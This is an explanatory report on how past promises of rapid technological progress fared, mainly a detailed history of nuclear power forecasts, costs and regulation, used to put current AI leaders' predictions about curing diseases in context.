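# Past promises of rapid technological progress, from nuclear power and genomics to early AI, and what they say about AI today

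## What counts as a promise, and how to tell whether it was kept

A compressed-progress promise is a public claim that a technology will deliver in years what would otherwise take decades. Scientists, politicians and company leaders made such promises about nuclear power, cancer research, the Human Genome Project (which set out to sequence all human DNA), nanotechnology and earlier generations of artificial intelligence. Leaders of AI companies are making them now. How did the earlier promises turn out, and how much should that affect how we judge the current ones?

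Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. In November 2026 he went further and said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (transcribed in Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

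### Four tests

People often disagree about whether a technology was hype or came true in the end. Both sides can be right, because they are usually judging different things. An engineer who watched a reactor power a town has seen the promise of nuclear power kept, but a household that expected cheaper electricity may still be waiting for its bill to fall.

Four tests separate these verdicts. A technology passes the test of working if it did what its promoters said it would, even once and at any price. It passes the test of cost if it reached the promised price, and the test of use if many people or firms took it up. It passes the test of benefit if the results people wanted from it, such as longer lives or cheaper power, followed. A promise only has to pass the tests it was about, so someone who promised a working machine by 1970 and built one by then kept the promise, even if nobody bought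 the machine.

Amodei makes a similar distinction, listing nuclear power and supersonic flight among advances that worked technically but had much less impact than they might have. He blames regulation and misplaced fears. Others would dispute that explanation, but a single verdict of "success" or "failure" would hide the gap between a technology working and people using it.

The choice of test can change the result enormously. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget. Only 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and half a percent also deliver the expected benefits. So of the projects that met both budget and schedule, about one in seventeen brought the benefits as well. These are individual projects, not whole technologies, and the percentages don't carry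 over. But somebody who checks only budgets will find that promises come true about half the time, and somebody who holds out for the benefits will find that they almost never do. (Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, leaves open which effect is meant.)

### How late is late?

The delay ratio is the time a promised result took divided by the time promised for it. If an inventor promises a household robot in 10 years and it arrives in 40, the delay ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means the result arrived on time.

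This report measures delay as a ratio, rather than in years, to make promises about different technologies easier to compare. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, pointed out that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by absolute cost and easier to compare by percentage overrun. A project's cost depends on what people are building, whereas its overrun depends on how realistically they plan, which is a problem planners in very different fields share. The delay ratio applies the same reasoning to time. It does make short promises look bad. For example, a one-year promise that takes three years scores 3, while a thirty-year promise that takes forty-five scores only 1.5.

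A promise with no date, such as "soon", has no ratio, so only the four tests apply to it. If a promise has a date but hasn't been kept, its ratio is a minimum that rises every year. A result promised in 1970 for 1980 and still missing in 2026 has a ratio of at least 5.6. Dropping such cases because they have no final ratio would remove the worst failures and make the average look better than it is. When a promise gives a range, such as five to ten years, it is fairest to use the later date.

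Conditional promises are harder to judge. The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's essay begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is a reasonable way to write a forecast, but the promise cannot be late until people agree that such a system has arrived, and they could argue about the definition indefinitely.

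### Forecasts, goals, sales claims and misquotations

A dated forecast is a person's honest estimate of when something will happen. A miss should count fully as evidence of how well people in that position can predict. In *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish such forecasts from scenarios (if this happens, that will follow) and plans (if someone does this, it will succeed). A plan should not be scored as a failure if nobody funded it, nor should a scenario if its condition was never met.

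When a government sets a political goal, such as a deadline for a cure, it is partly trying to direct money and attention, and the deadline may be much earlier than its own scientists expect. A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence about what experts believed. Finding that out requires looking at what the scientists said at the time.

A sales claim deserves less weight than a forecast because the person making it gains if the listener believes it. Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman had attributed overoptimistic business plans mainly to errors of judgment. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. The first budget for the Sydney Opera House, a standard example, was set low, at 7 million Australian dollars, to win approval before an election. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million.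 The gap between those figures is weak evidence of how well engineers can estimate costs, because the first was never their best estimate.

The same person can make both kinds of statement. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the "relics of the past" remark to a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock offering. It contrasts the remark with Amodei's 2024 essay, which made the timeline conditional and set different goals for different diseases. In that essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. This doesn't show that he was insincere in 2026, but it does make the essay a better guide than the video to what he expects.

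A remark can also change as people repeat it. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) turned "I think" into a promise in its headline, while EconoTimes, reporting the same sentence, described AI as making the diseases "less intractable". A historian who found only one of these headlines in forty years would score a claim that Amodei didn't quite make. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend judging only the prediction as its author wrote it at the time, because people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. This rule keeps critics from exaggerating a prediction and forecasters from softening it afterwards.

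### The outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls working with a team in Israel in the 1970s on a high-school textbook about judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, including the one from Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten.

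The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, a delay ratio of 4. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman stresses that a forecasting question has to define exactly what is to happen. His own question was when a completed textbook would be handed to the Ministry of Education. If he had asked when the book would be "basically done", nobody's forecast could have been proved wrong.

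The other teams that Fox remembered form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help forecast it. The 40 percent that gave up is a base rate, the share of cases in the class that turned out a given way. Forecasting from such a class is called the outside view, and forecasting from the details of one's own plan is called the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used these terms to explain that decision makers are too optimistic because they treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended the same method in 1977 as the "external approach". It later became a formal planning tool, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use it alongside traditional methods. People now use "outside view" more loosely, as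 LessWrong's *Inside outside view* notes, but a base rate still requires an actual class of cases.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of forecasting a new book's sales. Hardcover novels are a large but very mixed class, while the author's earlier books resemble the new one most, but there may be only three of them. Promises about AI raise the same difficulty, since they could be compared with earlier promises about AI, with medical research programmes, or with every technology that anyone ever called revolutionary. Kahneman and Tversky named the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia as problems so close to unique that a forecaster has almost no base rate to consult. This is a problem for anyone who wants to draw lessons from nuclear power and cancer. Their remedy was to change the quantity being forecast,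 and whole technologies do become more comparable when one measures how late each was relative to the promise.

A base rate also doesn't have to settle the matter alone. Kahneman and Tversky propose starting from the class average and moving toward the specific estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{specific estimate} - \text{class average})$$

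Here $\rho$ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, 0 for worthless estimates and 1 for perfect ones. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average for its type is 4,000, and $\rho$ is 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 8,800. If a technology's makers promise it in 10 years and similar promises took 40 on average, the same $\rho$ gives a forecast of 22 years. Much of the disagreement over whether "this time is different" is about $\rho$. Enthusiasts who dismiss the record are treating the specific evidence about AI as nearly perfect, while sceptics who cite only the record are treating that evidence as worthless. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and Kahneman later called the accuracy of the textbook forecast a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a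 rough idea of where the answer lies.

Relying on famous cases also introduces selection bias, because people remember these cases for how they turned out. Suppose that 50 of 100 promises came true. Writers remember half of the failures, because they make good stories, but only one in ten of the successes, because everyone soon takes those for granted. A reader then finds 25 failures and 5 successes, and concludes that 83 percent of promises fail when the true figure is 50 percent. The bias can also run the other way, if investors remember the winners. Nuclear power, the war on cancer and the Human Genome Project are all famous cases, so counting the failures among them would not give a base rate, but they can help show how promises go wrong.

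### How fast costs can fall

Many promises are really about price. For a wide range of products, the cost of a unit falls in a fairly regular way as makers gain experience, and engineers describe this with a learning curve:

$$\text{cost} = C_1 \times x^{-b}$$

$C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $x$ is the total number of units made so far, and $b$ sets how steeply cost falls. Each time $x$ doubles, cost is multiplied by $2^{-b}$. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, is therefore $1 - 2^{-b}$.

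If the first unit costs 100 dollars and $b$ is 0.322, the learning rate is 20 percent. The second unit then costs 80 dollars, the fourth costs 64 dollars, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about 11 dollars. If costs instead rise by 10 percent with each doubling, the learning rate is minus 10 percent and the 1,024th unit costs about 259 dollars.

The curve tracks cumulative production rather than time. If each doubling of total output cuts cost by 20 percent, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings. An industry that doubles its total output every two years would need about 21 years to get there. To do it in five years, it would have to double its total output about every six months. A promise that a technology will quickly become cheap therefore implies that a great many people will buy it while it is still expensive.

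### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step in a process that limits its total speed however fast the other steps become. If a share $p$ of the original time goes to steps that somebody speeds up $s$ times, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a process lasts 12 years and discovery takes 4 of them, $p$ is one third. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total to 8.4 years, a speed-up of about 1.43. Even instant discovery would cut it only to 8 years, a speed-up of 1.5. Fifty years of progress in five is a speed-up of 10. For this process to speed up that much, the steps that stay at their old speed could take no more than 1.2 of the original 12 years.

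Real drug development has a similar slow step. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The article concludes that curing humanity's ills within a decade is impossible. The seven-year figure alone doesn't prove that, because it leaves up to three years for everything else, though this is very tight for a drug that nobody has found yet.

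Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another. But he denies that the share of work slowed by these bottlenecks is fixed. He argues that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work and it takes a huge study to detect a small effect. By contrast, the mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

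The formula also describes a single project, so it limits how soon the first drug arrives but not how many arrive together. If laboratories start ten times as many good projects at once, they get ten times as many results after the same wait. Amodei's case relies on this kind of parallel work, which can run into its own bottlenecks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, reports Anthropic's statement that enrolment, not science, delays up to 80 percent of clinical trials. Ten times as many trials of the present size would need ten times as many patients.

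## Nuclear power, 1945 to 2026

After the Second World War the US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and put it in charge of both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power. In December 1951 one of its experimental reactors produced the first electricity from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994). In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. That year the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, made a prediction that has embarrassed the nuclear industry ever since.

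### "Too cheap to meter"

Strauss told an audience of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also predicted an end to large famines, effortless travel over and under the sea, and much longer lives. He said that a serious government body ought not to make predictions, but that he would make a few as a private person.

Some defenders of the industry say that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, rather than fission. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued in 1980 that he could not name fusion in public because the AEC was studying it in secret at the time of the speech. The forum cited Strauss's son, a biographer and former AEC staff. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NRC historian Thomas Wellock reports that he found no evidence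 for this in Strauss's papers. The topics that Strauss's staff suggested for the speech came from the civilian reactor programme, and the speech dealt with the discovery of fission and its economics.

Strauss's later remarks also suggest that he meant fission. A few days later, on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, reporters asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to be metered, just as water already was, and that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very", so he probably had not been promising it to his listeners' children. Wellock concludes that Strauss predicted a fission utopia in the foreseeable future, but that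 he was speaking for himself and not for the AEC or the industry.

Utilities disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken the remark very seriously, but William Laurence of the *New York Times* repeated it in articles and a book. Laurence expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete.

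The objection about fuel is the bottleneck arithmetic applied to money instead of time. Even if fuel were free, customers would still pay for the power station, the wires and the staff, so they would save only fuel's share of the bill. They would save even less if the new kind of power station were more expensive to build.

Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap. By the early 1980s it cost about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, including enrichment and disposal, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Running the plant cost about the same. But construction added from 1 cent, for older reactors, to 10 cents or more, for the most expensive new ones. Fuel was therefore about 30 percent of the cost of power from a cheap reactor and under 7 percent from an expensive one, so even free fuel would not have made electricity too cheap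 to meter.

Strauss gave no date, so his promise has no delay ratio. More than seventy years later, most places still meter electricity. Sam Altman of OpenAI has reused the phrase "too cheap to meter" for AI. The promise is poor evidence of what experts believed in 1954, because the people who would have to sell the electricity publicly rejected it, and their reason was correct.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

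Official forecasts of nuclear capacity were a costlier mistake, because governments and companies used them to plan power stations and uranium supplies. Capacity is the power that plants can deliver at full output. A large reactor provides roughly one gigawatt (GW). In 1972 the AEC forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had 99 GW in 1994, according to Gielecki and Hewlett, and about the same in 2000.

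The international forecasts were no better. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm (1975) expected 3,600 GW worldwide by 2000, with a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW. They also reproduced the AEC's forecast from December 1974, which was little changed from 1972. Five years later, in *Nuclear Power Development*, Krymm and Charpentier (1980) cut the IAEA's range to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW. The IAEA later reported that the actual figure at the end of 2000 was 351 GW, from 438 plants.

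| Forecast | Area | Capacity forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825 to 1,500 | 99 | 8.3 to 15.2 |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850 to 1,400 | 99 | 8.6 to 14.1 |
| US government, early 1979 | United States | 340 | 99 | 3.4 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450 to 3,950 | 351 | 7.0 to 11.3 |
| IAEA, 1975 | World | 3,600 to 5,300 | 351 | 10.3 to 15.1 |
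| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030 to 1,650 | 351 | 2.9 to 4.7 |

The 1975 forecast had a reasonable argument behind it. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour against 1.6 cents for oil, so a reactor would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. They also listed what could go wrong, including shortages of finance, slow licensing and public opposition, and noted that nobody could yet quantify several of these obstacles. Their total of 3,600 GW suggests that they gave the unquantified obstacles little weight. Even their forecast for 1980, only five years ahead, was 255 GW, whereas the world had 109 GW at the start of 1979.

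More experience didn't always improve the forecasts. Goodman and Krymm list successive predictions of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. They rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 75 in 1964, 95 in 1966, 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, then fell to 102 in 1974. The country had about 50 GW at the start of 1979. The 1962 forecast, made before the boom in orders, was the closest, and each later one through 1971 was further off than the one before.

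In 1979 the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, modelled what would happen if the government immediately stopped issuing construction permits but utilities finished every plant that already had one. It projected that US nuclear capacity would peak at 152 GW. The government never imposed such a ban, but capacity still ended up a third below that projection because utilities abandoned plants they had permission to build.

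Later forecasters erred in both directions. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected nuclear capacity of only 323 GW for 2020, as the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* notes. Capacity never fell that far. In 2007 the IAEA projected 447 to 679 GW for 2030, up from 370 GW at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007). Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) puts capacity at just 377 GW at the end of 2024 and gives the IAEA's latest high case as 992 GW by 2050. Even that is below the lowest figure Krymm and Charpentier expected for 2000. Their forecast allowed 20 years and is still unmet after 46, so its delay ratio is at least 2.3.

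### The boom in orders

The AEC spent the 1950s subsidising small reactors to find a design worth selling. By 1962 it had one, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. Small versions cost too much to compete with coal. Large ones were expected to be cheaper, but no utility wanted to risk buying the first. The manufacturers solved this problem by offering "turnkey" contracts, under which they designed, built and licensed the whole plant for a fixed price and then handed it to the utility (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*).

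In the first two of these contracts, the utilities paid about 180 dollars per kilowatt of capacity after an AEC subsidy, while a coal plant cost 110 to 160 dollars. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for 132 dollars per kilowatt with no subsidy. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so a reactor at that price was a better buy than a coal plant. Manufacturers signed 13 turnkey contracts before General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966.

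Those prices were sales claims in the sense of the previous section, since the manufacturers were losing money. General Electric admitted in its annual report for 1966 that "earlier commitments made to win customer acceptance of this new technology" were still reducing its earnings. The magazine *Resources* quoted the admission in its review of 1967 and also reported on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility. In 1966 the authority had estimated that power from a planned nuclear plant would cost 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 0.29 cents from coal. A year later its estimate for nuclear power had risen by 15 percent, and it judged the two about equal and ordered one plant of each kind.

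Most utilities kept buying reactors, ordering an average of 23 a year between 1965 and 1973, by Gielecki and Hewlett's count. The new reactors were much bigger than any that anyone had experience with. According to *Resources*, the reactors operating in 1967 averaged about 175 megawatts, while the latest plans called for about 900. So the estimates that made nuclear power look cheap were extrapolated from plants about a fifth the size, and the fixed prices that seemed to confirm them were below cost.

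Then growth in demand for electricity slowed. Demand had grown by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 percent a year, fast enough to double every 27. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most utilities had extended the old trend without allowing for economic growth or for customers using less when prices rose. Their spare capacity grew from about 21 percent of peak demand in 1973 to about 33 percent in 1982, even though they were cancelling plants as fast as they could.

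Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, puts the eventual total at 138. By the early 1980s, utilities had spent almost $10 billion on cancelled plants, counting only the sites with the highest spending. They cancelled more nuclear than coal plants partly because nuclear plants took longer to build and their cost had risen faster. Allowing for inflation, a nuclear plant due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as one completed in 1971, while the cost of a coal plant had roughly tripled.

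Reactor orders collapsed before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though people often date the collapse to the accident. US utilities placed 7 orders and cancelled 16 in 1975 and 1976, according to Montgomery and Quirk. Worldwide orders fell from 52 reactors in 1974 to 9 in 1978. In 1980, Krymm and Charpentier listed those falling orders and insisted that economics could not explain them. They blamed "human and political factors" and hoped for greater rationality. Four years later, the Office of Technology Assessment judged the cancellations sensible, given how uncertain demand and construction costs had become.

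### Why reactors became more expensive

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines whether reactors became cheaper as utilities built more of them. It fits the learning curve described in the previous section to the inflation-adjusted "overnight" costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 US nuclear plants. The learning rate was minus 115 percent, meaning that costs rose as utilities built more plants.

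That means each doubling of total US capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by 2.15. After three doublings, a plant would cost about ten times as much as at the start. Engineering guidelines for new reactors typically assume that each doubling lowers the cost by 1 to 10 percent. At 6 percent, three doublings would have made the plant 17 percent cheaper.

A cost series that starts with the earliest plants will exaggerate the rise, because it includes the turnkey plants, whose reported prices were so far below their true cost that Montgomery and Quirk considered comparisons with them "next to worthless". But costs kept climbing long after the turnkey contracts ended. In 1982 dollars, a typical plant cost about 430 dollars per kilowatt in 1971 and 1,020 in 1978, and the median plant under construction in 1983 was expected to cost 1,725. A negative learning rate also doesn't prove that building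 reactors makes them more expensive. Total capacity grew throughout the 1970s, so anything else that raised costs during the decade will look like an effect of experience.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs also rose within each of the four standard designs of which the United States had built more than 8 GW, enough to expect savings under the guidelines. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. Plants of the same design were not identical, however, and differences between sites may explain part of the increase.

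To find out where the money went, they compared the costs of one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987, using a government database that divides the cost of a plant into 61 accounts. The design was nominally the same in both years, but hardly any account got cheaper. Indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision, scheduling, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72 percent of the increase. The rest came from direct costs, which cover the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

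Productivity on the building site fell as well. The researchers found that between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour in the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete fell by 50 percent. Productivity was also declining across the US construction industry, but five to six times more slowly. Interviews with workers help explain the difference. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded spaces, or scheduled at the same time as another crew.

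After 1987 the main cause of rising costs changed. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor uses natural air flow to cool the containment building in an emergency, so that operators have less to do. This required separating the building's steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer now had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick. The thicker steel accounted for 70 percent of the increase in the containment building's direct cost between 1987 and 2017.

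Westinghouse hoped to offset this by making large sections in factories, but it didn't work. At the two US sites that built AP1000s, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. They still had to weld, pipe, wire and inspect the factory-made sections. A budget based on those guidelines would have been far too low even if nothing unusual had happened.

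### How much was regulation?

Amodei, in the essay discussed earlier, blames regulation and misplaced fears for nuclear power's disappointing impact, and there is good evidence that regulation mattered. Montgomery and Quirk found that costs rose before 1970 mainly because suppliers, builders and the licensing office struggled to keep up with orders. They thought changes in licensing were the main cause after 1970. Opponents of new plants had won environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards.

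After these changes, plants needed more material and labour. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a typical 1971 design with plants due for completion in 1982 to 1985 and found that electric cable had increased from about 2,000 to about 5,000 feet per megawatt. Skilled labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt, for a plant begun in 1967, to 21.6. New earthquake rules replaced simple pipe supports costing hundreds of dollars with shock absorbers costing many thousands. In one example, structural steel cost two to three times as much as steel of the same quality in an ordinary building, almost entirely because of paperwork and inspection. Florida Power & Light built two reactors at its St. Lucie site that were meant to be identical apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in management. The second, finished seven years after the first, cost about 50 percent more.

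Yet plants facing the same federal regulator varied widely in cost. Among those under construction in 1983, the Shoreham plant on Long Island was expected to cost 3,500 dollars per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire plant 840. Location explained some of the difference, since plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40 percent more. Experience also explained some of it. Each site that a utility had already built on cut the cost of its next plant by 8 to 10 percent, according to an analysis by the energy economist Charles Komanoff that the office reported. Individual companies were therefore learning even as the industry's average cost rose, but much of the work had gone to utilities building their first reactor.

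Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure regulation's share of the cost increase. They estimate that safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site caused about 30 percent of the rise in the containment building's direct cost from 1976 to 2017. This is probably closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because they counted design changes and falling worker performance separately, although safety rules were behind some of the design changes and may have hurt performance indirectly. Their list of reasons for the rise in indirect costs, taken from the government database, begins with the proliferation of safety rules and includes redesigning plants during construction to satisfy them. But direct containment costs were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for the whole plant.

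Regulation was probably the largest single reason a reactor begun in 1975 cost more than one begun in 1967. It doesn't explain why one company paid four times as much as another, why workers stood waiting for tools, or why utilities wanted so few plants once demand had slowed. Cheaper reactors would have faced the same slump in demand.

### France and South Korea

Other countries built reactors differently, and their record shows whether the American experience was inevitable. France committed to a national nuclear programme in 1974, with a single state-owned utility ordering long series of similar plants. Reactors supplied about 10 percent of its electricity in 1977 and 1978, and about three quarters by 2000. No large economy has come closer to the future that forecasters of the 1970s imagined. Around 1980, a French plant took about half as many hours of labour per kilowatt as an American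 one.

Researchers disagree about whether France also avoided rising costs. In a 2010 study, Arnulf Grubler called the French programme "a case of negative learning by doing". Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found in 2015 that costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. They also found that new designs raised costs, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues, who review both studies. Both results can be true, because costs can fall within a series of identical reactors but jump each time the country moves to a new model, leaving the average higher at the end than at the beginning.

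French planners also overestimated demand, though by much less than the Americans did. The official forecast in 1973 was for France to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000. It used 303 and 430, according to figures compiled by Global Chance. France had built for the higher numbers and was left with more nuclear capacity than it needed. American utilities in this position cancelled their plants, whereas the French state finished them. A country can therefore pass the test of use partly because of a forecasting mistake.

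South Korea offers the strongest evidence that costs can fall. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compared overnight costs in several countries and found that South Korea's fell as it built more reactors. It concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time. Critics, including Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2017), objected that overnight costs leave out much of the financial risk of building reactors, especially from interest and delays.

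The objection matters a great deal for slow projects. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of 100 dollars, which excludes interest, would have cost 154 dollars in total at the earlier share and 286 at the later one. Leaving out interest weakens the Korean case less, because South Korea has built its reactors faster than most countries, giving interest less time to accumulate.

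A more serious problem is that hardly any of the cost figures from China, Japan and South Korea have been checked by anyone outside the companies and agencies that build the plants, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note. They also note that all three countries have short construction times. Those times are real, and faster construction usually goes with lower costs, but the size of the Korean cost decline is less certain. If it is roughly right, the American learning rate describes how one country built reactors and should not be used to forecast costs elsewhere. The countries that did better kept the same firms building similar plants without lengthy interruptions, which US utilities never managed for long.

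### Vogtle and the revival of the 2020s

US builders tried again in 2009, when they began building two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners expected to pay 14 billion dollars and to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The first entered service in July 2023 and the second in 2024. Measured from 2009, they took 2.0 and 1.9 times as long as planned. The Associated Press, in a report carried by *Newsday*, calculated that the project cost the owners 31 billion dollars, plus 3.7 billion that Westinghouse had paid toward it, for a total of about two and a half times the original estimate. The owners of the other US AP1000 project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending 9 billion dollars.

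Reactors worldwide generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 9 percent of all electricity, IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports. Nuclear power's share peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996, according to figures from the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report* cited by RenewEconomy, an outlet critical of nuclear power. The share has since fallen because total electricity use has grown much faster than nuclear output. In 1980, the IAEA forecast a share of 26 to 35 percent by 2000.

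The industry's plans are again very large. Government targets now total 1,457 GW by 2050, nearly four times today's capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high* (2026). The association, which represents the industry, concedes in its *Executive Summary* (2026) that even tripling capacity would eventually require building reactors about six times as fast as now. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China, while operators permanently closed seven.

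Many of the new plans depend on small modular reactors, which manufacturers would make largely in factories and ship to the site. This is a sensible response to past failures, since productivity collapsed on building sites, while factory-made solar panels have become much cheaper. But the savings come only with volume. Published estimates of the learning rate for small reactors go up to about 10 percent. At that rate, the twelfth reactor would cost about 31 percent less than the first, and a manufacturer would have to build 96 to halve the cost.

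Energy Northwest, a public utility in Washington state, plans to build up to twelve small modular reactors at its Cascade site. Amazon is backing the project and has the right to buy power from the first 320 megawatts. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reports that the developers had not yet applied to the NRC for a permit at the end of November 2026. TMIA's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, whose title shows that it favors renewables over nuclear power, reports that no small modular reactor anywhere started up or began construction in 2025.

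Technology companies need electricity for AI data centres sooner than anyone can build a reactor, so most of their recent deals involve plants that already exist. In October 2026 Google agreed to finance upgrades to 11 reactors owned by Constellation Energy. Google's Amanda Peterson Corio writes in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026) that these will add 890 megawatts by the end of 2032, about as much as one large new reactor and years sooner than one could be built. Oracle arranged to buy power from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin (World Nuclear News, *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations*, 2026). Owners are also bringing three closed US reactors back into service (Hale, *Three dormant US nuclear reactors are being restarted*, 2026).

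These buyers are avoiding construction, the part of nuclear power that went wrong. An existing reactor's construction costs are in the past, its fuel is cheap, and it runs most of the time. The deals are good evidence that old reactors are valuable, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can build new ones at a reasonable price. The 890 megawatts is also about a tenth of a percent of the gap between the AEC's lowest forecast for 2000 and the country's current nuclear capacity.

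### The four tests applied

Nuclear power worked, and it arrived on time. In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a five-year programme that included building the country's first full-scale nuclear power station. The station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957. Reactors have also become more reliable. US plants ran at under 60 percent of their potential output in most years from 1973 to 1987, while the world average in 2025 was 83.7 percent.

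No country has ever had electricity too cheap to meter, but the more modest promise that reactors would undercut coal came true for a while. The Office of Technology Assessment had no doubt that US nuclear plants completed by the early or mid-1970s produced much cheaper electricity than coal. By 1984, it expected the typical nuclear plant still under construction to be more expensive than coal over its lifetime.

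Forecasters in the 1970s promised several times as many reactors as the more than 400 that now exist in 31 countries, and utilities ordered plants on that basis. By the forecasters' standard, nuclear power came into wide use in only a few countries, such as France, although 400 reactors would count as wide use for almost any other machine that costs billions of dollars.

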